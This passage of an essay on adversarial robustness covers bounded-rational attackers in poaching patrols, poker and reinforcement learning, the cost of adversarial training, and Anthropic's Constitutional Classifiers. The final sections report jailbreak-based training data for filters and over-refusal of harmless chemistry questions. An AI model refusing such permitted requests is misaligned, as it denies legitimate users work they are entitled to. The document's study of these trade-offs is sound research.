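INTERCEPT had the best F1 score in both years. Kar and colleagues attribute this partly to the data, which were too sparse and unreliable to support a complex model. CAPTURE sometimes predicted that attacks were almost certain in 80% of the park, and it took about six hours to train, too long for rangers with limited computing power. But a simpler model wasn't always better, since a single decision tree did worse than CAPTURE in 2014.

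Kar and colleagues also sent rangers to two areas that INTERCEPT predicted were risky and that rangers had seldom patrolled. In a month they recorded 25 signs of illegal activity, including a poached elephant and a roll of elephant snares, compared with a historical average of 2.28 a month. Trespassing accounted for 19 of the 25. Excluding trespassing, the count was 6 against an average of 2.08, and some of that increase could have come from looking harder in neglected places. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) call the trial inconclusive because it had no control group.

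Xu and colleagues ran larger trials in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, in areas that their model rated as high, medium and low risk. They report that the trials confirmed the model could predict poaching in both parks. By then PAWS used general machine-learning methods, and its patrol planning accounted for the uncertainty in each prediction. On historical data, accounting for this uncertainty increased the number of snares that patrols would detect by an average of 30%.

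These results show that poachers' behaviour is regular enough to predict, but not that poachers make mistakes. A poacher who avoids the largest herd may have misjudged the risk, or may live too far away to carry the meat home. Decision trees can predict the choice without distinguishing these reasons, which is enough to send rangers to next month's likely sites. This approach is less useful for predicting what poachers will do when the patrols change.

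In 2015, Sinha and colleagues predicted poaching in Uganda more accurately than SUQR did, using a flexible model that assumes only that small changes in patrols cause small changes in behaviour. But they argue that accurate predictions don't guarantee good patrols. If rangers have always patrolled in much the same way, even thousands of recorded attacks contain little information about how poachers would respond to a very different plan. The defender needs records of attacks under a variety of plans to find the best one.

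### What mistakes reveal about the attacker

A defender can also use mistakes to work out what an attacker wants. A maximiser who always picks option 1 reveals that it is the best, but not by how much. Under quantal response, how often the attacker picks each option provides this information:

Uᵢ − Uⱼ = (1/λ) × ln( probability of i / probability of j )

If an attacker picks one option 75% of the time and another 25%, and λ is 7.6, the first is worth about 0.14 more to them. If they pick both equally often, the two have the same value. If the attacker always chose the better option, the defender would have to change the defences until the attacker switched to learn the difference in value.

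Wu and colleagues prove that an attacker's payoffs are much easier to learn when the attacker chooses imperfectly. If the defender has m possible actions and can observe the exact probability of each attacker response, m well-chosen strategies are enough to recover every payoff difference that affects the attacker's behaviour, however many options the attacker has. When the attacker always chooses the best option, known methods may need a number of observations that grows exponentially with the size of the game.

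In practice, the defender has to estimate the probabilities from individual attacks, which gets harder as the attacker gets better at choosing. With λ at 7.6, an attacker with two options picks the one worth a unit less about once in 2,000 choices, so the defender would take a long time to estimate that option's value.

The defender also has to know λ to recover the payoffs. An attacker with high stakes and a low λ can behave exactly like one with low stakes and a high λ, because only the product of λ and utility enters the formula. The defender can predict the same attacker's next choice without knowing λ, but not how that choice would change if the attacker became more skilled.

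### Attackers who fake their mistakes

If a defender learns from past attacks, a skilled attacker may have a reason to choose badly on purpose. Suppose the developer uses defence A for a trial period of 100 attacks, then keeps it for good if fewer than 60 of them use option 1 and otherwise switches to B. A maximiser who always picks option 1 does 600 units of damage in the trial and then 4 units per attack. If they pick it only 59 times, they do 395 units in the trial and then 6 units per attack. They do 205 fewer units of damage during the trial but make up the difference after 103 more attacks.

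Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) study this problem in general in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*. Their defender learns by asking about the attacker's payoffs or observing the attacker's best responses, and the attacker responds as if it had different payoffs. The attacker must find false payoffs that lead the defender to a plan the attacker can exploit. Birmpas and colleagues show that, in several versions of the problem, the attacker can always compute the best possible false payoffs, or something close to them.

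*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies how a defender responds when any attacker can consistently imitate another type of attacker. The defender has a list of possible types and a probability for each, but must choose a strategy knowing that the behaviour they observe may be faked.

In the example, the developer could ignore the trial and estimate the share of attackers, s, who are maximisers in disguise. If the rest choose at random, A loses 6s + 2.67(1 − s) per attack after the trial, which is less than B's loss of 4 only if s is under 40%.

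The developer could also keep counting after the trial, and switch to B permanently once option 1 makes up more than 60% of all attacks so far. A maximiser can then do no more than about 4 units of damage per attack on average, the same as against B. The developer still keeps the benefit of A for as long as attackers are careless. This requires the developer to notice every attack and change the defence quickly. It also needs some allowance for the first few attacks, when chance alone could push the share above 60%.

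MATCH with a fixed β gives an attacker fewer ways to manipulate it, because it doesn't learn from the attacker's choices. But it still uses an estimate of the attacker's payoffs, which the attacker could try to distort.

Faking mistakes makes most sense for a single attacker who expects to return many times. One poacher among hundreds would catch less by setting snares in poor places, and would share any benefit from misdirected patrols with the others.

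## Training against attackers of adjustable or unknown skill

The calculation for maximisers in disguise also applies when no attacker is pretending but the developer doesn't know how skilled the next one will be. If the attacker is a maximiser with probability π and otherwise picks one of the three options at random, the average loss with defence A is again 6π + (8/3)(1 − π), which exceeds defence B's loss of 4 when π is above 0.4. At π = 0.4, attackers pick option 1 in 60% of attacks, which is the threshold found earlier.

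The developer still needs a way to estimate π. Records of past attacks help only if the developer was using A at the time. Against B, all three options do the same damage, so a maximiser has no reason to prefer any of them.

### Trusting a model of the opponent part of the time

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, used a similar mixture to prepare poker programs for a particular opponent. They start with a model of the opponent's play, which may be incomplete or out of date, and alter the game so that a hidden random draw before each hand forces the opponent to follow the model with probability p. Otherwise the opponent can play as well as possible. An equilibrium strategy for the altered game is called a restricted Nash response.

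When p is 0, the program prepares for a maximiser, and when p is 1, it plays the best response to the model. A p of 0.75 would suit an opponent who has probably changed how they play a quarter of their hands. The two defences are a one-move version of this method, where the model is random choice and p is 1 − π, so defence A is better when p is above 0.6.

Johanson and colleagues prove that a restricted Nash response wins as much against the model as any strategy with the same or a smaller worst-case loss. The choice of p therefore determines how much the player risks losing if the model is wrong.

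They tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em against seven programs, two of which were very weak. For each opponent they set p so that a maximiser could gain only about 100 millibets a hand. A millibet is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. The table averages their published results. Under "right model", a strategy plays the program it was designed for, and under "wrong model", it plays the other six and a near-equilibrium program. The equilibrium strategy uses no model, but the table includes its results against the same opponents for comparison.

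| Strategy (millibets won per hand) | Five stronger programs, right model | Five stronger programs, wrong model | Two weak programs, right model | Two weak programs, wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the model | 145 | −54 | 1,609 | −395 |
| Restricted Nash response | 115 | 46 | 438 | 9 |
| Equilibrium | 63 | 55 | 67 | 54 |

For the five stronger programs, the restricted response keeps most of the gain from knowing the opponent and gives up only 9 millibets when the model is wrong. On these averages, it beats the equilibrium strategy if the model is right more than about 15% of the time. The full best response beats the restricted one only if the model is right more than about 77% of the time. For the two weak programs, that threshold is only about 26%, because their mistakes are so large that exploiting them fully justifies a greater risk of the model being wrong. These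 break-even points would be higher if the other opponents had studied the strategy and played to maximise their winnings against it.

Johanson and colleagues also let a program switch among four counter-strategies during matches of 1,000 hands. Against two competition programs they had not modelled, the program won more than the equilibrium strategy when it switched among restricted responses, but did poorly when it switched among best responses.

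### When the model comes from limited data

The guarantee for restricted responses concerns winnings against the model, which may differ from the actual opponent. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, studied this problem with Orange, a poker program that plays slightly too aggressively. As they raised p, their strategies won more against the model of Orange but eventually did markedly worse against Orange itself. When they built the model from fewer than 100,000 games, raising p made the strategies both less profitable and more vulnerable.

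The source of the data mattered too. A model based on a million games of Orange against itself was useless, because those games never reached many of the situations a different opponent would create. Sinha and colleagues raised the same concern about poaching records collected under unchanging patrols.

Johanson and Bowling's solution is to set p separately for each decision the opponent might face. One version uses

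p = p_max × n / (n + s)

where n is the number of times the opponent has faced that decision, and s controls how quickly confidence grows. If s is 1, a single observation gives half the maximum confidence and nine observations give 90% of it. If there are no observations, the program treats the opponent as a maximiser at that point. Johanson and Bowling prove that, with p_max at 1, this method finds the best strategy for the worst belief in a set of possible starting beliefs about the opponent, each worth at most s observations. The worst case still plays a part, but its influence shrinks as data accumulates.

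A variant in which confidence rises linearly over the first ten observations worked with any amount of data. With only 100 or 1,000 games, it gained very little over the equilibrium strategy, but it added little vulnerability unless p_max was 1.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, check the finished strategy instead of relying on the model. Their program looks for statistically reliable departures from equilibrium play, builds a cautious model from them and computes restricted responses at several values of p. Before using a strategy, it calculates the most any opponent could win against it and rejects the strategy if this exceeds a set budget. A mistaken model can therefore reduce the program's winnings but can't push its expected loss over the budget.

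In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, a restricted response with p at 0.5 achieved 46% of the available gain against one opponent and was 6% as vulnerable as the best response. Choosing at random between a best response and the equilibrium strategy was much riskier. With the same model and p, its worst-case loss was 2.04 chips a hand, compared with 0.15 for Li and Huang's method.

The safety check requires the exact worst case, which a computer can find for a small card game but usually not for a large image classifier.

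### Assuming the wrong level of skill

A developer who models attackers with quantal response may choose the wrong rationality parameter λ. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, tested how much this matters for a defender who places decoys in a computer network. In 144 scenarios where the defender's model of the attacker contained errors, planning for a quantal attacker always gave the defender a better result than planning for a maximiser. The improvement ranged from 46% to 175% across these scenarios and 25 further game settings.

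For moderately rational attackers, the two plans were nearly identical, although Rahman and colleagues had expected the quantal plan to win by spreading decoys over more targets. Most of its advantage came from ties, where the attacker values two or more targets equally. The standard calculation assumes that the attacker will then choose the target that is best for the defender. If attacks on two tied targets would cause losses of 2 and 6, the calculation uses 2. An attacker who is equally likely to choose either target causes an average loss of 4, and a hostile one could cause a loss of 6.

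Ties are common in real networks because several machines often run the same vulnerable software. In one of the two networks, nine targets tied and the standard calculation overstated the defender's result by about 17 points. The comparison therefore uses an unusually convenient maximiser, and the results don't show that planning for a quantal attacker beats planning for the worst case. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same weakness with a defence that also tolerates small errors in the defender's assumptions about the attacker's rewards and rationality.

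The defender's best achievable result was lowest when λ was about 0.5, so a moderately irrational attacker was more dangerous than a perfectly rational one. As with strategy 2 in the earlier example, this can happen only because the game isn't zero-sum.

The benefit of planning for a quantal attacker also depends on the algorithm. In *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*, Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020) warn that some existing methods can produce strategies that do worse than equilibrium play, even against a quantal opponent. They identify a method that exploits quantal opponents better than earlier variants and is also less vulnerable to an opponent that maximises its payoff.

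### Raising the attacker's skill during training

Bounded rationality can also be useful in training when the developer expects a maximiser. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues use it to train simulated robots in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023). In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Here one program, the protagonist, learns to control a robot while another, the adversary, learns to push it off course. If the adversary is too good at the start, the protagonist may never learn the task. Mądry and colleagues saw a similar failure in small networks, which put every picture in the same class when trained against strong attacks.

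Reddi and colleagues' method, Quantal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (QARL), makes the adversary clumsy at first by rewarding it for acting unpredictably. Let μ be the protagonist's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and ν the adversary's. J is the protagonist's total reward, and H is entropy, a measure of how random a policy is. The protagonist maximises and the adversary minimises

J(μ, ν) + β · H(μ) − α · H(ν)

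The temperature α sets how much the adversary values randomness compared with doing damage. The adversary's best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(−J/α), where J is the protagonist's reward if the adversary takes that action. This is quantal response with λ equal to 1/α. If one push reduces the protagonist's reward by one unit more than another, the adversary chooses the more damaging one over the other 52% of the time when α is 10, 73% when α is 1, and over 99.99% when α is 0.1.

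Training then lowers the temperature step by step:

1. Draw several temperatures from a probability distribution.
2. Train the adversary at those temperatures while the protagonist's policy stays fixed, then train the protagonist while the adversary's stays fixed.
3. Shift the distribution towards zero, but not so far that the protagonist's expected reward drops below a set minimum or the distribution changes too abruptly.
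4. Repeat with the new distribution.

In theory, the adversary starts completely random. In the experiments, the mean temperature started at 0.05, with a target of 0.001. How random the adversary is at a given temperature depends on the scale of the rewards.

Reddi and colleagues tested QARL on 15 simulated control problems, including balancing a pole and making a four-legged robot run. They measured how well each protagonist performed, including against a new adversary trained to beat it. They also measured robustness to changes in conditions such as mass and friction, with no adversary present. The table gives average changes relative to a standard learning method, soft actor-critic, trained with no adversary.

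| Training method | Performance | Robustness to changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial reinforcement learning | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Adversarial training with added noise to escape poor solutions | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Adversary's strength rises on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Adversary's strength rises as the protagonist improves | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

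The comparison in the last two rows is the most informative, because both methods adjust the difficulty automatically. QARL does this by limiting how well the adversary chooses its pushes, while the other method limits how hard it can push. QARL did much better, which suggests that its advantage doesn't come just from starting with an easy opponent. In a separate test, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze while the adversary blew wind at it. The robot trained with QARL learned to anchor itself with one leg and coped with winds four times stronger than in training, while standard adversarial training failed to solve the task.

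This training doesn't assume that real attackers make mistakes. The adversary makes mistakes early on only to make training easier, and by the end it is close to a maximiser. If real attackers are less skilled, the worst-case limit still applies to them, as long as training has found a good solution and the attackers have no more power than the adversary had.

A badly chosen schedule can undermine this. When Reddi and colleagues allowed only very small changes in temperature, the adversary was still not rational when training ended. When they allowed large changes, the protagonist couldn't adapt, so its performance fell and the schedule stalled.

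*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents trained against attacks of one fixed size were robust mainly to attacks of about that size, and did poorly against much smaller or larger ones. Agents trained against attacks of randomly drawn sizes were robust over a wider range.

### A probability distribution over attacks

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, extend this randomness to the whole attack by describing the attacker with a probability distribution, p(x′ | x, θ). This gives the chance that an attacker facing a model with parameters θ will change the input x into x′. If all the probability is on the most damaging change, training against this distribution amounts to worst-case training. If the distribution is random noise that ignores θ, the result is close to average-case training.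 Between these extremes, the developer can allow for several kinds of attack, or for an attacker who follows the model's gradient imprecisely.

Their models are also Bayesian. Instead of a single value for each parameter, they learn a distribution q over possible values, starting from a prior distribution. The defence in training maximises

mean over θ from q of [ sum over examples of ( mean over x′ of log p(y | x′, θ) ) ] − distance of q from the prior

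Here p(y | x′, θ) is the probability that the model gives the correct label after the attack. The objective averages over changes to the input, as in average-case training, but these changes can depend on the model's weaknesses.

The objective is also more cautious than a strictly Bayesian one, which would use the logarithm of the mean probability. Arce and colleagues use the mean of the logarithms because it is easier to compute. If two equally likely attacks leave the correct label with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the strict version gives −0.69 and theirs gives −1.20. Their version therefore penalises a model more heavily for failing badly against one of the attacks.

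The defence used in operation leaves training unchanged and works backwards from each suspicious input, x′. It estimates which original inputs an attacker could have turned into x′, using the training examples as candidates. If x′ is four times as likely to have come from a particular training example of a 3 as from one of an 8, the model's prediction for the 3 counts four times as much. This requires keeping the whole training set available and calculating the probability of each attack, which has no convenient formula for most repeated-step attacks. An "online" version also gives more weight to the parameter values that best explain x′.

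Arce and colleagues tested both defences on MNIST's handwritten digits. In this table, the rows labelled "training" are for models trained on equal numbers of attacked and unmodified digits.

| Defence | Unmodified digits | One-step attack | 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 32% | 6% |
| Training: one-step attack | 87% | 44% | 14% |
| Training: one-step attack plus random noise | 96% | 81% | 67% |
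| Training: mixture of attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% |
| Training: attacks generated by a neural network | 96% | 81% | 60% |
| In operation: offline | 87% | 80% | 77% |
| In operation: online | 89% | 83% | 81% |

Adding noise to the one-step attack used in training raised accuracy against the 50-step attack from 14% to 67%. Arce and colleagues present this as evidence for modelling uncertainty about the attacker. But their worst-case baseline used only one-step attacks, which Mądry and colleagues had found could leave a network defenceless against repeated steps. The result shows that randomness can strengthen a weak form of worst-case training, but not whether it improves on the usual form, which uses repeated steps.

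The defences also worked when the task was to predict a number. For wine quality, the 50-step attack increased the typical error of an undefended model from 0.75 to 15.19. Training against the mixture of attacks reduced this error to 1.09, and training against the neural-network attacker reduced it to 0.90. On a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, the mixture did better, with an error of 2.93 compared with 3.71 for the neural-network attacker. So even with these few options, the best assumed distribution varied with the task.

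The assumed distribution doesn't have to match the real attack exactly, since the noisy one-step defence also helped against 50-step attacks. But training averages over that distribution, so an attack given a 1% probability gets only about 1% of the weight, however often real attackers use it. When the defence is in operation, a wrong distribution also makes it trace the input back to the wrong originals, so it may discard a correct prediction.

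### Allowing for errors in the assumed distribution

Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, combine quantal response with caution about whether the predicted behaviour is right. In a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses imperfectly and also prepares for the others to depart from their expected behaviour. If m is the predicted distribution of an opponent's choices, one version of the risk-adjusted loss is

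maximum over q of [ mean loss under q − (1/τ) · D(q, m) ]

where q is any alternative distribution and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from m. The opponent can do anything, but the formula subtracts a penalty for unexpected behaviour. This maximum has a simple form:

(1/τ) · ln( mean under m of exp(τ × loss) )

As τ approaches zero, it becomes the ordinary mean under the predicted distribution, and as τ grows, it approaches the worst case. For defence A and a prediction that the attacker chooses at random, the risk-adjusted loss is

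(1/τ) · ln( [ exp(6τ) + 2 exp(τ) ] / 3 )

This reaches 4, the loss with defence B, when τ is about 0.46. A developer with a lower τ picks A, and one with a higher τ, who is more cautious, picks B.

The alternative distribution that reaches the maximum here is a quantal response with λ equal to τ. The threshold is higher than the 0.22 found earlier for a quantal attacker because the penalty makes the developer give that attacker less weight than if they were sure to face one.

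The formula also limits the loss from a wrong prediction. For any distribution q that attackers actually follow, the average loss is at most the risk-adjusted loss plus D(q, m)/τ. Small prediction errors therefore do little harm, but a large one can still lead to the full worst-case loss.

Risk-averse quantal strategies also change only gradually when a player's estimates of the payoffs change, which isn't true of Nash equilibria. Suppose two players each earn 1 if both go left and 0.99 if both go right. Under a standard rule for choosing between equilibria, both go left, but if the second payoff rises to 1.01, both go right. A program that estimates payoffs from data could switch back and forth because of tiny errors.

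Gonzales and colleagues tested the method in two cooperative computer games, so the opponent was a partner who made mistakes. In Stag Hunt, two players earn 4 each if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. Hunting a hare always earns 2. The most risk-averse programs hunted hares. When their partners behaved normally, they earned about a third as much as the less cautious programs, which hunted stags. The risk-averse programs lost little when partners became unpredictable, while the stag hunters' rewards fell sharply.

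Risk aversion sacrificed less reward in Overcooked, where two cooks have to coordinate in a cramped kitchen. Moderately risk-averse programs did about as well as the others with their usual partners. When the partner did something fixed and unhelpful 30% of the time, the risk-averse programs kept 60–80% of their reward, while programs based on Nash equilibrium or on quantal response without risk aversion kept less than 40%. With unfamiliar partners, too, programs based on quantal response alone did about as well as those based on Nash equilibrium. Gonzales and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement mainly to risk aversion.

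## What worst-case training costs

Worst-case training needs extra data and computation, and it usually lowers clean accuracy, though researchers disagree about whether that loss is unavoidable. Without these drawbacks, a developer could use it everywhere and never ask how attackers behave. Every alternative accepts some extra danger from a skilled attacker in order to reduce them.

### Many weak clues and one strong one

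In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) constructed a simple problem in which no model can be both very accurate and robust. As in Balcan and colleagues' experiment, each example has one strong feature and many weak ones that an attacker can reverse. Here the strong feature equals the label, +1 or −1, 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak feature is drawn at random from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on η times the label, where η is a small number.

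Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each weak feature has the same sign as the label about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the randomness, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A model with standard training therefore relies on the weak features, since together they predict the label better than the strong one.

An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η, or 0.06, reverses all the weak features at once, so their average has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The strong feature hardly changes, because its two values differ by 2.

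A model can ignore the weak features and get 95% right with or without an attack, but it can't improve on one score without losing much more on the other. After the attack, an example whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an unmodified example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The model has to treat the two alike. The attacked kind is 19 times as common (95% against 5%), so each percentage point of clean accuracy gained by trusting the weak features costs 19 points of adversarial accuracy. If p is how often the strong feature is right, the general limit is

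adversarial accuracy ≤ [ p / (1 − p) ] × clean error

When p is 95%, a model with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% adversarial accuracy, and a model with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. More data doesn't raise these limits, because they apply even to the best possible classifier.

Tsipras and colleagues also looked for the conflict in real pictures. When training pictures were scarce, worst-case training sometimes raised clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, because the altered pictures served as extra examples. As they added pictures, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. If a shortage of data fully explained the loss, adding pictures should have reduced it.

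### Whether the problem or the training is to blame

The limit depends on the two classes overlapping once the attacker has moved them. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that classes of real pictures don't overlap like this. They compared pictures with different labels by the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest pair in CIFAR-10's training set differed by 0.212, almost seven times the most an attacker is usually allowed to change a pixel, 0.031. In SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the closest pair differed by 0.094 after they removed three duplicate or very noisy pictures.

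If all classes are more than 2r apart, there must be a perfectly accurate classifier that withstands any change up to r. It gives each picture the label of the class with the nearest possible member. This works because a change of up to r leaves a picture within r of its own class and more than r from every other. Yang and colleagues therefore blame the training methods. The robust methods they tested did much better on training pictures than on new ones. For two of the methods, the gap narrowed with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce memorisation.

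However, constructing the classifier in this proof requires every possible member of each class, which no training set contains. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) develops this objection in a theorem called "No Free Robustness". The theorem describes a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an algorithm can always reach perfect clean accuracy, but a learner may be unable to find the robust classifier from the available data.

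More training data helps a great deal. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network given worst-case training on CIFAR-10's own pictures reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy against a 40-step attack. When 90% of the training pictures came from an image generator, the same network reached 94.4% and 73.8%. Both scores rose by about 17 points, so the first model was far from any built-in limit. Doubling the weight on robustness in the training objective from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points and adversarial accuracy by 0.6, so it didn't simply trade one kind of accuracy for the other.

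Changes to the training method can also improve both scores. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports such gains on three image datasets.

Part of the remaining gap may come from the test itself. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people pictures that an attack had altered to fool their best model. From this small study, they estimate that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their original labels, so people's answers are marked wrong too. Formulas fitted to their training runs also predict that adversarial accuracy will level off near 90%.

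This weakens the argument from distance, because an attacker may be able to reach a picture that people would label differently even when the dataset's nearest picture of another class is far away. Still, 90% is well above what any model has achieved, and most of the improvement so far has come from better data and training. I think the conflict is probably real for photographs but much smaller than the usual losses suggest.

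### The gap on image benchmarks in 2026

RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, tests every model with AutoAttack. It doesn't list standard models for comparison, so *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) matched RobustBench's 186 robust models with standard ones. The table lists the most robust model on each dataset. The last column gives the average loss of clean accuracy across all the robust models, compared with standard models of the same or a similar design.

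| Dataset and largest change per pixel | Best standard model | Most robust model, clean | Most robust model, under attack | Average loss, similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 out of 255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 out of 255 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4 out of 255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

Comparing the most robust model with the best standard one overstates the cost, because the two often differ in design as well as training. When Bunzel compares only pairs of models with exactly the same design, the average loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points.

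The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024. The largest network that Wu, Song and colleagues trained reached 95.8% clean and 75.0% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 82.5% and 44.1% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was seven points higher than that of the leaderboard's most robust model, and its adversarial accuracy was almost the same.

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% with Mądry and colleagues' 2017 method to 71% in 2023. It has risen by only about four points since. The paper also reports that extra computation improves robust training less than standard training.

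Computation is a large part of the burden of worst-case training. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the usual ten-step attack multiplies the computation in each training step by nine. Their best model, which sorts tiny pictures into ten classes, took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

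Better methods reduce the computation that worst-case training needs. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to each picture and then smooths it with a filter that preserves edges, both in training and in use. Combined with worst-case training, this method reached 74.3% accuracy against AutoAttack, slightly more than Bartoldson and colleagues' best model, with about 35% as much training computation. It reached 73.0% against a version of the attack that accounts for the random noise. But its accuracy on clean pictures was 90.1%, compared with 93.7% for Bartoldson and colleagues' model. Stalder and colleagues attribute most of a similar shortfall against another model to small differences in training and the use of less generated data.

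### When worst-case training lowers robustness too

Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023), in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, found cases where worst-case training reduces both clean accuracy and robustness, so a developer who gives up the first does not always gain the second. This happens when training data are scarce and the attack is directed, meaning it removes information about the object the model has to recognise. Examples are a sticker over part of a stop sign or motion blur on a flying bird.

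In their mathematical example, one signal separates two classes perfectly, and many random numbers carry no information. The attacker can weaken the signal but not reverse it. Suppose the signal is +6 for one class and −6 for the other, and the attacker can move it 4.5 towards zero. Each example also has 10,000 random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and there are only 25 training examples.

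With so few examples, some combination of the random numbers will match the training labels by chance. Clarysse and colleagues study the model that separates the training examples by the widest margin. This model weights the signal and the chance pattern by how far each one separates the examples, 6 for the signal and about 20 for the chance pattern. Worst-case training reduces the signal to 1.5 in every training example but does not change the random numbers, so the weights become 1.5 and about 20. The model then relies much less on the signal, which is the only feature that helps it classify new examples.

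Their formula gives approximately these results for new examples:

| Training | Wrong without an attack | Attack changes the answer | Wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.6% | 32.6% | 32.6% |
| Worst-case | 32.6% | 24.0% | 45.5% |

Worst-case training lets the attacker change the model's answer 9 percentage points less often, but it raises the clean error by 29 points, which more than cancels the benefit. Clarysse and colleagues prove that, when there are fewer examples than random numbers, training against a stronger attack always increases errors under attack in this problem.

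The same pattern appeared in Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto various backgrounds. The attacker could change the lighting on the bird or blur it. With 20 training pictures, worst-case training raised the error under both attacks, though only slightly for blur. With 50, training against blur helped. There was still enough data to learn the task, since standard models had a clean error below 10% even with the smallest training sets in the comparison.

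Stopping training early didn't remove the problem, but worst-case training did help against ordinary small pixel changes, even when images were scarce. A developer who has only a few dozen examples and expects a directed attack should therefore compare worst-case training with standard training. Training against a weaker attacker may work better even if the real attacker will do as much damage as possible.

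### What filters cost language models

Developers of language models can train the model itself to refuse harmful requests or put separate filters around it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two such filters from Anthropic. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

A language model writes training examples for the filters from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Other programs translate, reword and disguise the examples, and a language model invents further attacks based on known jailbreaks. This is a loose form of worst-case training that uses a language model instead of a gradient to search for attacks. The filters leave the guarded model unchanged, so the drawbacks are refused requests and extra computation.

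The first prototype filters covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai because their developers had put robustness first. Improved filters for the same subjects refused about 1.74%. A version for chemical weapons alone raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The developers had added many more examples of harmless content, reset the thresholds and built the filters from a smaller model.

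A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier design with three newer ones. The table shows compute use relative to the earlier filters.

| Design | Computing cost | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and answer | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads the answer together with the prompt | 150% | 0.038% |
| A cheap filter, then a costlier one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 0.036% |
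| A probe, then a costlier filter for suspicious cases | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The probe in the final design takes a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second filter, and the system then combines the two scores. If only the probe gives a false alarm, the system does some extra computation but doesn't refuse the request. Testers also found the lowest rate of serious weaknesses in this design.

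The filters now require less computation. If the earlier filters still added about 25% to the computation needed to run the model, the final design would add about 1%. Newer underlying models and other engineering improvements account for part of the reduction.

The fall in refusals is harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but when they measured the earlier design again they got 0.073%, which would make the fall about a third. The 2025 figure came from 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. The newer rates count every refused request, including any that were actually harmful, so wrongful refusals may be rarer than these rates suggest.

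An average refusal rate doesn't show which users are refused most often. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals for harmless chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other filters did. A chemist may therefore get refusals that most users never see.

These losses are still far smaller than the six-point loss on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that the filters protect against only a few kinds of harmful answer, while an image classifier with worst-case training has to resist every possible mistake. Like strategic training, the filters benefit from narrowing the attacker's goals.

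### How much evidence of an attacker the cost requires

The less worst-case training costs, the less evidence of a skilled attacker a developer needs to justify it. Let c be the clean accuracy it loses and g the adversarial accuracy it gains. If a share a of inputs come from an attacker who finds the worst change, and all errors are equally bad, worst-case training is better when

a > c / (c + g)

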